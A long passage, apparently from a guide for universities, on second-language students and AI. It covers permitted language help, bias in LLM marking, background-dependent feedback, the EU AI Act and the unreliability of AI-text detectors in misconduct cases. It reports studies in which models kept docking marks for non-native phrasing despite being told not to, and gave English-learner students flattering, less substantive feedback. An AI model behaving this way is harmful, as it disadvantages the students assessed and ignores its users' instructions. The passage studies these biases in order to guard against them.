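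The assignment therefore has to state whether English counts, and for how many marks. Where it does not, students could correct, rephrase or translate their own draft, written in any language, and keep that draft. York already advises students to save their drafts and notes in case of a query. Each claim in the final version would have to appear in the draft at the same strength, so in the microcredit paragraph "may be one reason" would be acceptable but "a key factor" would not. A bilingual member of staff could check a Vietnamese draft if a question arose, so the university would need to know in advance which languages it can check.

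Where English does count, students could write part of the work under supervision, or limit AI to pointing out errors. For the microcredit paragraph, the student might ask the chatbot to list and explain the mistakes without rewriting anything. The student would then have to decide whether "believe" meant "trust", a decision about content that only they can make. *Voice Under Revision* tested rewriting, not lists of errors, so it is a reasonable guess that a list would better preserve the student's voice. A list at least gives the student practice in writing the corrected sentences.

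Language and content cannot always be separated. In a law essay, a tool that changes "may" to "must" has changed the answer. In history, much of the argument lies in the order of the evidence, so a tool that restructures an essay also changes its argument. Technical vocabulary is harder to classify. If a student writes "the thing the bank takes if you cannot pay" and the model supplies "collateral", the essay contains a term that the student may not know. An economics lecturer might fairly want to assess knowledge of that term, while a lecturer in a course on rural life might not care.

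Clearer English will also sometimes raise the mark for content, even when the student's ideas have not changed, because a marker cannot credit an idea that is too garbled to follow. Melbourne accepts grammar checking only if it "has not resulted in marks being gained", but no lecturer could establish that without marking both versions. It would be more honest to accept that correction can gain marks and to allow it for everyone, because the essay then earns credit for ideas the student already had.

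Çelik recommends testing a rule on a multilingual student before adopting it, and putting such students on the committees that write the rules. A committee could do both in an afternoon. It would take a real paragraph, with the writer's consent, apply each of the five kinds of help to it, and ask the writer which versions still express what they meant. It would then ask several lecturers which versions its draft rule allows. If the lecturers disagree about the rephrased version, students will not be able to apply the rule either.

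## Marking students' work with a language model

A rule against marking students on their English protects second-language students only if the marker follows it. Some lecturers have begun pasting essays into chatbots to save time, so the marker may now be a language model. A model may give the same answer a lower mark when the English is less fluent, even though it applies one prompt to every script and does not get tired. Any such bias would affect less fluent students across the whole cohort.

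### How a model arrives at a mark

The usual method needs no technical skill. A lecturer gives the model the question, the student's answer and a rubric (the criteria and what each grade requires), and asks it for a mark. The prompt can also include marked sample answers. A more demanding method is to tune the model on marked scripts until its marks resemble the human ones.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used the simple method on 761 pieces of degree work by psychology students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and no version was best for all three. Supplying the university's full rubric didn't improve any model's marking and made Gemini clearly less accurate, so a lecturer who pastes in the rubric can't assume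 the model is applying it.

A student's English can affect the mark a model gives in several ways. Some rubrics include a line about clear expression, which a model may weight more heavily than the lecturer intended. Human and model markers can also let an overall impression influence the scores for separate criteria, so that awkward English lowers the score for argument. Researchers call this a halo effect in human markers, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests models for it. If all the top-scoring samples in the prompt are in fluent English, the model may also treat fluency as a sign of a top answer.

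Tuning a model on marked scripts can also bias it against English learners. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) explains that when the scripts include few high-scoring English learners, the model learns from other students' work what a good answer looks like and marks the strong learners too low. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) found no such distortion in the marking of science answers when the training data included English learners in their natural proportion. It also cites a 2024 finding by Wilson and Huang that a system for marking writing added no bias against English learners but copied the bias in the human marks.

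### The same answer in different English

To isolate the effect of language, an experiment has to change only the wording of an answer. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tried this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, using 20 questions each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They wrote a correct answer to each question in standard academic English, then altered it in three ways: with grammar and spelling errors, in casual English, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8" in a line of algebra.

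Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, marked every version on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompt instructed them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English, but they still did so in the essays.

| Change to the essay | Average marks lost, Llama 3.3 | Average marks lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
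| Casual English | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The published averages and effect sizes imply that Qwen took exactly one mark off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing and nothing off the other two. No change of wording made a statistically significant difference in programming, and only one did in mathematics, where Qwen took off 0.40 for non-native phrasing.

Jadhav and colleagues explain the difference between subjects by how easily a model can verify the answer. A numerical answer is the same in any variety of English, whereas an essay requires an overall judgement that depends partly on its wording. This explanation is plausible, but every answer in the experiment was meant to be correct, and both models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how models mark a partly correct proof, where the marker has to judge from the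 student's wording how much they understood.

The researchers also suggest that Qwen was milder on essays because its training text was more multilingual. This is a guess based on only two models, and Qwen was the one that penalised non-native phrasing in mathematics, which counts against this explanation. The essays were artificial, the researchers wrote and scored them themselves, and rewording an essay can slightly weaken its argument. I would not expect current models to take off as much as 1.35 marks, but the instruction to ignore style failed in this study and may fail with them too.

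The best evidence of no bias comes from newer models and from text without errors. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 504 research papers in two kinds of correct English, one with the varied vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native writers and one with the narrower range typical of non-native writers. Six other models then reviewed each version, and none gave the two significantly different overall scores. GPT-5.5, for instance, preferred the native-like version of 17% of the papers and the other version of 14%, and rated the two equally on the rest. The method could have detected a bias, because when the researchers told three of the models to give weight to style, all three clearly favoured the native-like versions.

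The same models did give higher marks to confident writing. In a second pair of rewrites, which differed only in how cautiously they stated their claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. The cautious rewrites had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, so most real essays would lose less. But expressing the right degree of doubt is hard in a second language, and a student who writes "I think this is maybe one reason" may lose marks even when the evidence justifies the caution.

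Spelling seems to matter less. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system built by their employer, Acuity Insights, on short answers about workplace and study situations. Randomly changing 30% of the characters, which makes a sentence barely legible, lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98 out of 5. The system's design is probably part of the reason. GPT-5-series models check for particular content, such as a way of settling a disagreement, and the system calculates the score from what they find. The result may not hold for learners of English, because their errors are not random typing errors and four in five of the students described their English as native or close to it.

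### Real essays by second-language writers

Experiments with rewritten text can miss how a model marks the mix of errors, phrasing and organisation in real learner writing. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays and had it score 12,100 others. Speakers of 11 languages wrote those 12,100 essays in 2006 and 2007 for TOEFL, an English test that many universities use for admission. Human examiners had already placed each one in a low, medium or high band.

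Within the same band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Of the essays examiners had rated low, the model moved 52% of those by the European group into a higher band, but only 34% of those by the East Asian group. The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of them and the model treated the two groups in opposite ways.

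Gayed acknowledges that the bands are wide, so the European writers may have been better on average within each band. The public data give only the bands, not the examiners' exact scores, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is bias. TOEFL essays are also marked on the quality of their English, which may not be true of a history essay.

A model might also mark differently depending on who it thinks the writer is. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark about 5,600 essays by American school pupils and, in separate sessions, guess whether each writer was a native speaker. Its marks for non-native writers were further from the human marks when it guessed their background correctly. But essays with the most learner features are the easiest to identify and, quite possibly, the hardest to mark, which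 could explain the pattern even if the model did not respond to the writer's identity. GPT-4o guessed correctly about 82% of the time, compared with the 90% it would have achieved by always answering "native". Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kevin Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's ratings of short essays did not vary significantly by first language.

The work of Corsi and colleagues is the most relevant to ordinary university coursework, although they do not break down their results by first language. They measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as its length and range of vocabulary. Together with the university the assignment came from, these features explained 11% of the variation in human marks and 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks. More complex sentences went with higher marks from the models but not from the lecturers. This is a correlation, and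 good students may write more complex sentences. But many second-language students have a smaller English vocabulary than their classmates, so a marker that relies more on surface features could disadvantage them.

All three models also squeezed the marks towards the middle. Work that lecturers had marked below 50 out of 100 got 11.6 points too many on average, and work they had marked at 70 or above got 11.9 too few. A second-language student with a weak essay might therefore gain more marks from this than they lose for their wording, while one with an excellent essay could lose marks for both reasons. Adding a second or third model does not solve the problem, because the three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, more than three times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

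### When a model is fairer than a lecturer

Human readers also penalise learner writing. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or a later deadline, or declined a request. Native speakers had rewritten each email, keeping its content. Each of 1,536 Japanese people read one email and rated its writer on three five-point scales, without any information about that person.

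Human raters scored the learners 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (whether the writer seemed friendly, trustworthy and considerate). All six models also rated the learners lower on every scale, though mostly by less. GPT-5.4's gap was close to the human raters' on fluency (0.95) and slightly larger on status (0.62). The models also scored learners differently according to their first language, while the human raters' scores did not differ significantly by first language.

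These raters were members of the public judging people, and lecturers marking content may do better. Van Oostendorp, Zijlmans and van Hout, in *Marking L2 written exam answers in an EMI context*, ran a grading experiment with Dutch university lecturers and found that neither students' learner English nor marking in a foreign language affected the grades. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues that found signs academics rated the same abstracts lower when they were in non-native-like English. Mancho Barés and Aguilar Pérez (2020), in *EMI lecturers' practices in correcting English*, found that lecturers who insisted they did not teach English still corrected some of it in exams. These corrections show that the lecturers noticed the errors, though not that they deducted marks for them.

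A model is most likely to mark more fairly than a lecturer when answers are either right or wrong, or when it checks for listed points and a formula converts them into a mark. It may also be fairer than a lecturer who marks down good English on suspicion that AI wrote it. For discursive essays, a lecturer is the safer choice, especially for the strongest and weakest work. A lecturer's prejudice affects only the scripts they mark, and a second marker may offset it, but a model's bias affects every student and a second model will probably repeat it.

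### Feedback that depends on the student's background

Feedback on a draft can be unequal even when it includes no mark. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. They then repeated the request for the same essays with one added sentence about the student, for example that the student "has an English language learner designation".

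When the same essays were attributed to students described by race, language or disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantial criticism. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing*, a report for Education Week (Sparks, 2026), quotes comments in which a student described as an English learner got a spelling correction and a reminder to capitalise "I", while a student with no description was advised to add evidence. An English learner may well want the spelling correction, but it does harm when it replaces the advice about evidence, because the student then improves the English of an argument that is still weak.

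The Stanford study used school essays and old models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3). Newer models may behave better, but a university can avoid most of the risk now by keeping feedback tools separate from student records and asking lecturers, like students, to describe the task instead of the person in their prompts. One teacher Sparks interviewed leaves out students' backgrounds and gives the tool a rubric and a skill to work on. For a second-language student, a suitable prompt would be "comment on the argument first, then list the five language errors that most obscure the meaning". Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects in the study, but removing them has no drawback.

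### A paired check before using a model to mark

A department can measure the language penalty on its own exams. A tutor rewrites 40 answers by second-language students in fluent English, and a second tutor throws out any pair whose versions differ in content or in the strength of a claim. The model then marks each version several times, because its marks can vary from run to run, and the department compares the averages. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper ten times, the scores typically varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

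Suppose, with invented figures, that the learner version gets an average of 0.4 marks out of 10 less than the fluent one across 40 pairs, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the average is 1.0 divided by the square root of 40, or 0.16. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, from about 0.1 to 0.7 marks. The model is probably penalising learner English, but the department cannot yet tell whether the penalty is trivial or serious. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 marks either side would take about 100 pairs.

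Most students would not notice an average loss of 0.4, and in about a third of the pairs the learner version would even get the higher mark. But over an exam with ten such answers, the variation between pairs largely cancels out, leaving the average loss.

A marking penalty for second-language English has its greatest effect near the pass mark. Consider a hypothetical group of 200 second-language students whose exam marks would be normally distributed, with a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2, if their English made no difference. With a pass mark of 5, 32 of them would fail. If each lost 0.4 points, about 50 would fail, roughly 18 of them because of their wording. At the two ends of the interval, losses of 0.1 and 0.7 points, the number failing would be 36 and 68 respectively.

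Adding 0.4 to every second-language student's mark would be a poor remedy, because the loss depends on how a student writes, whatever their first language. The department could instead prompt the model to check for specific points, then test the new prompt on previously unused pairs. Lecturers should also mark the scripts near the pass mark themselves, without seeing the model's mark. They should include scripts from just below the pass mark to well above it, since the models in the British study gave weak work marks that were far too high.

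Lecturers can be tested on the same pairs, as long as no lecturer sees both versions of an answer. Their penalty and the model's should be compared relative to the spread of marks, because a model that marks within a narrower range will also produce a smaller penalty. Suppose the lecturers take off 0.6 for learner English and their marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, while the model takes off 0.4 and its marks have a standard deviation of 0.8. The lecturers' penalty is then 0.4 of a standard deviation and the model's is 0.5. The model takes off fewer marks but pushes second-language students further down the ranking, which matters wherever a university awards prizes, places or degree classes by rank.

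### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for prohibited behaviour during tests. A system can fall outside this class if it does not materially influence the decision. An example in the Act is software that checks, after grading, whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A university could therefore use a model to look for unfairness in human marking with fewer legal duties than if the model did the marking.

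The company that supplies a high-risk system must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee and overrule it. A university that uses the system must appoint competent people to oversee it, keep its automatic records for at least six months, and tell students when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A public university must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system. If a university turns a general-purpose chatbot into its own marking tool, it may take on the supplier's duties too.

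These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses listed with it. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person, so the delay does not permit a university to let a model fail students unsupervised. The Act sets no maximum for a language penalty, so a university that finds a loss of 0.4 marks will have to decide whether that is acceptable. The Act will generally not apply to a British or Australian university marking its own students at home.

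## Handling suspected use of AI

Many universities use AI-text detectors to check essays that lecturers suspect were written by AI. The detectors that researchers tested in 2023 flagged second-language students' work more often than their classmates' work, and critics have objected to this bias since then. The leading commercial detectors probably no longer have it, at least for work that students wrote without help. But many second-language students use AI to correct or rephrase English they wrote themselves, and detectors flag a large share of these edited texts.

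### Why careful English can look machine-made

Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model works out the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, d₁ to d_N, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁) )

The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, reverses the sign and then undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

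Suppose a model gives four consecutive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. If the writer swaps the last word for an unusual one with a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises to 10. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because a model mostly uses words to which it gives a high probability.

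Learner English can raise or lower the score. A small vocabulary lowers it, because the student keeps choosing common words, while errors raise it. In the microcredit paragraph, for example, a model would give "many farmer" a lower probability than "many farmers". A student who checks every verb and plural, or has software do it, removes these errors but keeps the common words. A detector based on perplexity is therefore most likely to flag students who write simply and correctly, as many language classes teach them to.

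Learners' errors raise the perplexity of their writing while their limited vocabulary lowers it, and the balance between these effects differs between languages. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that the logarithm of perplexity in Czech essays averaged 3.48 for learners and 3.19 for native-speaking schoolchildren, the opposite of the pattern in English. They attribute this to Czech grammar, whose many word endings give learners more chances to make errors. Among the learners, more proficient writers had lower scores, as one would expect if errors disappear faster than vocabulary grows.

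### The 2023 finding and the replies to it

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5.1% of the American ones. All seven mislabelled the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, which had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording.

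The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language. Liang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the detectors then flagged many more of them. The experiment, now part of Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), supports the explanation based on vocabulary. But ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so some of the new flags may have been correct.

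Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find copied text, replied that all 91 TOEFL essays were under 150 words and that the study did not include its own detector, which needs at least 300. It then tested its detector on up to 2,000 texts each by native speakers and learners. On texts of 300 words or more, the false-positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly labelled as machine-written) was slightly above 1% for both groups, with no significant difference. On shorter texts, the rates were well above 1% and the gap was larger.

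This is reassuring, but Turnitin was testing its own product, mostly on short school-style essays because it had no comparable collection of university work. Even with 2,000 texts in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference between, say, 1% and 1.6%.

In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation behind TOEFL, built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admission test. They reported near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. They trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of essay, so the study shows that an unbiased detector is possible but doesn't establish that the detectors universities buy are unbiased.

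Al Ali and colleagues tested three types of detector, one of them commercial, on Czech texts and reached a similar conclusion. The detectors did not systematically flag learners more often, and the modern ones worked without relying on perplexity. The kind of text mattered much more than whether the writer was a learner. The simplest detector, trained mostly on news, fiction and other published writing, wrongly flagged 8.7% of learners' essays and 6.2% of native speakers', a difference that could be due to chance. It also flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A low error rate on one kind of writing is therefore weak evidence that a detector will be accurate on another.

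In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 AI detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a native speaker had edited it. On the originals from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of these manuscripts, and four flagged fewer than 1%. Human editing lowered the share of manuscripts that MAGE flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6%.

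Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The detectors are research tools rather than the products universities usually buy, and the researchers used them as downloaded, so the rates near 100% may partly reflect thresholds set for other kinds of text. The study also had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. It is still a good reason for lecturers not to paste essays into the first free detector they find online.

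*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best evidence on a current commercial detector. The researchers ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged almost nobody in the three admission rounds before applicants could make much use of ChatGPT. The researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken TOEFL or IELTS.

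GPTZero gave the researchers free access, and they counted only its high-confidence flags, a stricter standard than some lecturers will apply. Applicants to a competitive programme also probably write better English than many first-year students. But the essays were real, were 250 to 500 words long, and came from people with a strong reason to write carefully.

Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, calls it "ludicrous" in 2026 to claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers, citing the reliability of Pangram, a newer commercial detector. The post is mainly about novelists and does not test student essays. Newer evidence on unaided writing favours Chakrabarty's view, but it covers only a few products.

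### Students who edit their own work with AI

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested two AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 abstracts published in 2013–15. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after Google's Gemini 3 Flash edited them to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For 336 abstracts from 2023–25, some of which may already have contained AI writing, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49% after the same edit. In this later group, Pangram flagged 92% of the edited theology abstracts and 70% of those in computer science, so students in the humanities may be at greater risk of being flagged.

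These edits went beyond fixing grammar because the prompt asked for a rewrite with at least some changes. The texts were abstracts by published researchers, and the study did not test translation. Students would probably trigger fewer flags if they only corrected articles and plurals, and more if they had software translate a whole draft from Vietnamese, since the software would write all of the English.

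The detectors were working as intended. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. A flag can therefore correctly identify AI wording without showing whose argument it is or whether the student broke a rule. In a course that lets students rephrase their own drafts with AI, as the Boston writing classes did, a correct flag is not evidence of misconduct.

Students working in a second language are the most likely to be flagged for AI help that the university permits. At Boston, they asked ChatGPT for revision more often than their classmates did, so a detector would flag more of them even if it had the same error rate for every student's unaided writing.

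### How many flagged students are innocent

The chance that a flagged student is innocent can be much higher than the detector's false-positive rate, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that 800 second-language students each hand in an essay, and 80 of the essays are machine-written. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays flags 64 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 36 of the 720 students who wrote their own work, so 36 of the 100 flagged students are innocent.

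| False-positive rate | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.3% (the 2023 average for TOEFL essays) | 64 | 441 | 87% |
| 5% | 64 | 36 | 36% |
| 1% | 64 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 64 | 1 | 1% |

The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat, which nobody knows. The assumed 10% is plausible. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. But if only 16 of the 800 students cheated, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 13 guilty students and 8 innocent ones, so 38% of flagged students would be innocent.

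Permitted editing changes the result much more. Suppose that 200 of the 720 honest students used AI to rephrase their own English, as their department allowed, and that the detector flags 40% of them, close to GPTZero's lower figure for edited abstracts. If it flags only 1% of the other 520, it flags 80 honest students who used AI and 5 who did not. With the 64 guilty students, that makes 149 flagged students, of whom 57% broke no rule. The false-positive rate for unaided writing, which suppliers advertise, then has little effect on the outcome.

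Running a second detector is less of a safeguard than it seems. If the seven detectors in the 2023 study had made errors independently, all seven would have wrongly flagged the same essay in at most 3% of the TOEFL essays. The actual figure was 19.8%, because the same features of an essay caused errors in every detector. For the same reason, some honest students are probably flagged repeatedly. If errors were random, a 1% false positive rate would flag about one honest student in five at least once over 24 essays. The actual share is probably lower, with errors concentrated on fewer students.

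### Universities that have switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University in the United States did a similar calculation in 2023. It had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a false-positive rate of 1% implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers. This estimate is slightly high because a false-positive rate applies only to papers that people wrote, but the true number would still have been in the hundreds. According to Do, who runs an education technology company, Vanderbilt judged the tool too unreliable and switched it off.

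Other universities later decided against using AI detectors. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* lists UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Waterloo cited the tools' unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusation. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reported in October that American universities were still moving away from detectors. Aformeziem, a doctoral student at Strathclyde, argues that British universities should stop using detection as the main evidence in misconduct cases until the tools have been independently validated.

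The main argument for keeping detectors is that they save staff time. Aformeziem acknowledges, in reply to a reader, that oral examinations and staged submissions take more staff time per student than take-home essays, which helps explain why universities bought software instead. But investigations also take time. If each of the 100 cases in the example above took two hours, the total would be 200 hours, enough for a 15-minute conversation with each of the 800 students. A case that goes to a panel probably takes much longer than two hours.

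Staff at a university that switches off its detector may still suspect students of using AI, and their suspicion can be worse for students than a detector result because there is no report to challenge. The admissions study is a rare measurement of suspicion without a detector. The programme required applicants to confirm that they had not used generative AI, but it did not screen essays with a detector and had no system for investigating suspected use.

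In the 2025 round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Some flagged applicants may have drafted the essay themselves and then used AI to translate or rewrite it, which the programme also banned. English probably explains only part of this difference, because the gap was wider between international and domestic applicants than between those who did and did not submit a language test score.

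Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially among international applicants, and grammar, style and clarity improved more than content. But in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than others. Isley and colleagues estimate that each such essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for about 400 items of information about the applicants. Applicants who used AI had 2.32 such essays on average, so their estimated chance of admission fell by about 3.5 points. Among applicants with essays of equal quality, the estimated reduction was about 6 points.

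The unadjusted gap was about five times larger than the adjusted one, so most of it reflected other differences between the applicants, and some of the rest may too. An experiment with five of the programme's admissions officers makes a real penalty more believable. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written, even after adjustment for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero had flagged them.

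Of the essays the officers thought AI had probably written, GPTZero classified only 68% as AI-generated, so if GPTZero was right, the officers were often wrong. Half of the essays in the test were AI-generated by design, so a larger share of the officers' suspicions would be mistaken where AI use is rarer. An applicant wrongly suspected in this way loses marks without notice, evidence or a chance to reply. The same can happen in a department without a detector if lecturers quietly mark down English that seems too good.

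### The ombudsman's cases

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. In July 2025, it published six case summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. Five of the complaints came from students accused of misconduct.

In one complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), Turnitin had reported a high percentage of AI-generated text in an international student's assignment. The university's panel recorded that the student had admitted in an oral examination to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the transcript contained no such admission. The student had said they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The panel also had not asked for notes and drafts, which the university's procedures required,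 or considered whether Turnitin's detection might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA upheld the complaint in part but accepted the university's separate finding of collusion, because someone else had helped with the work more than the proofreading policy allowed.

The OIA fully upheld the complaint of another international student, who received a mark of zero after Turnitin flagged the student's work and the university held an oral examination. The university had not shown the student any of its evidence beforehand. The examiners tested the student's knowledge of the subject some time after the work was submitted, but did not ask how the student wrote it. The student had used Grammarly, believing that it was permitted for people whose first language was not English, and the university never properly addressed that explanation. In *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative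 AI detection tool* (Times Higher Education, 2025), Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London said of the cases that there is still "a huge amount of confusion" about how far students may use AI.

Detection software flagged an essay by a student with autism, who had already been cleared after the same software flagged an earlier essay. This time the panel compared the essay with the student's other work, but did not share all of that evidence or properly consider the student's plans and notes. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university looked again and found no misconduct. The case fits the expectation that a detector will wrongly flag the same writers repeatedly.

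In the fourth case, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay that cited sources that did not exist. The student said these were recording errors and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why this evidence did not persuade it, and the university agreed to reconsider.

The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in an oral examination to using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. The university had already made sure the student knew the rules, and it had considered the student's notes and their written and spoken replies. The OIA found the mark of zero proportionate. In the last complaint, an MBA student used a detector to argue that a marker's feedback was partly machine-written. The OIA agreed with the university that the marker's own account deserved more weight, since detectors "can be unreliable".

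The OIA upheld complaints mainly because universities hid evidence, ignored drafts or gave no reasons. It did not decide in any of these cases whether AI had written the work, and it did not rule that universities must stop using detectors. It chose the cases for what universities could learn from them, so the three upheld out of six don't show how often universities get it wrong. Academic disciplinary complaints of all kinds made up only 5% of the 4,234 complaints the OIA received in 2025, or about 210, and it usually rejects them. According to its *Trends in complaints*, generative AI "has not been an area of rapid growth within our casework". But a student with a light penalty has little reason to spend months on a complaint, so many wrong findings may never reach an ombudsman.

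### A fair procedure

A university that keeps using an AI detector should first test it on its own students' work. It could take 300 essays by second-language students and 300 by others, all written before ChatGPT's release, after checking that data protection law allows it to upload them. If the detector flags none of the 300 in a group, the true false-positive rate for that kind of essay is probably below 1%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of essays. Staff should then correct 50 of the old essays with the tools the university permits and run the detector on them again. If it flags 20 of the 50, the university will have to give up either the permission or the detector, because keeping both would mean accusing students who followed the rules.

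When a detector flags an essay, someone who knows the subject should read it before anyone contacts the student. That person should look for evidence in the work itself, such as sources that do not exist, claims that contradict the assigned reading, or an answer to a different question. A second-language student's fluent English is not evidence of AI use, regardless of the detector's score. References that appear false also need checking, because a student who read an article in translation may have recorded its English title wrongly.

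If suspicion remains, the university should write to the student. The OIA's *Casework note* asks universities to state which rule the student may have broken and why they think so, to share all the evidence, including the software's report, and to give enough notice of any meeting. It is good practice to say which passages caused the suspicion. The letter should be in plain English, so that the student understands the accusation well enough to respond properly, and should say where to get independent advice, for example from the students' union.

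The student should then be able to show how they wrote the essay, using notes, drafts, chat records or a version in their first language. Drafts can distinguish honest from dishonest students better than a second detector. Suppose that four in five honest students can produce convincing drafts, but only one in five dishonest students can. Of the 100 flagged students in the first example, about 42 would produce drafts, and 31% of those would be dishonest. Of the 58 without drafts, 88% would be dishonest. Those 58 would still include about seven honest students, so a lack of drafts is not enough to decide a case. It should count for even less if the university never told students to keep drafts.

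A conversation about the essay can test whether the student understands it, but it also tests spoken English. A student may understand an argument well but explain it haltingly to three strangers. The university can reduce this problem by sending the main questions in advance, letting the student bring the essay and giving them time to reread passages. If the student drafted the essay in Vietnamese, a Vietnamese-speaking member of staff could ask some of the questions. The OIA also says that examiners should usually allow for how long ago the student did the work, and should ask how the student prepared it. The case about synonyms showed that an accurate transcript protects both the student and the university.

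Examiners may also compare the essay with the student's earlier work, but they should say which pieces they are using and let the student explain the differences. A timed exam is a poor comparison for an essay the student revised for three weeks with permitted software. If the detector also flags work the student wrote before ChatGPT or under supervision, it is probably reacting to the student's style.

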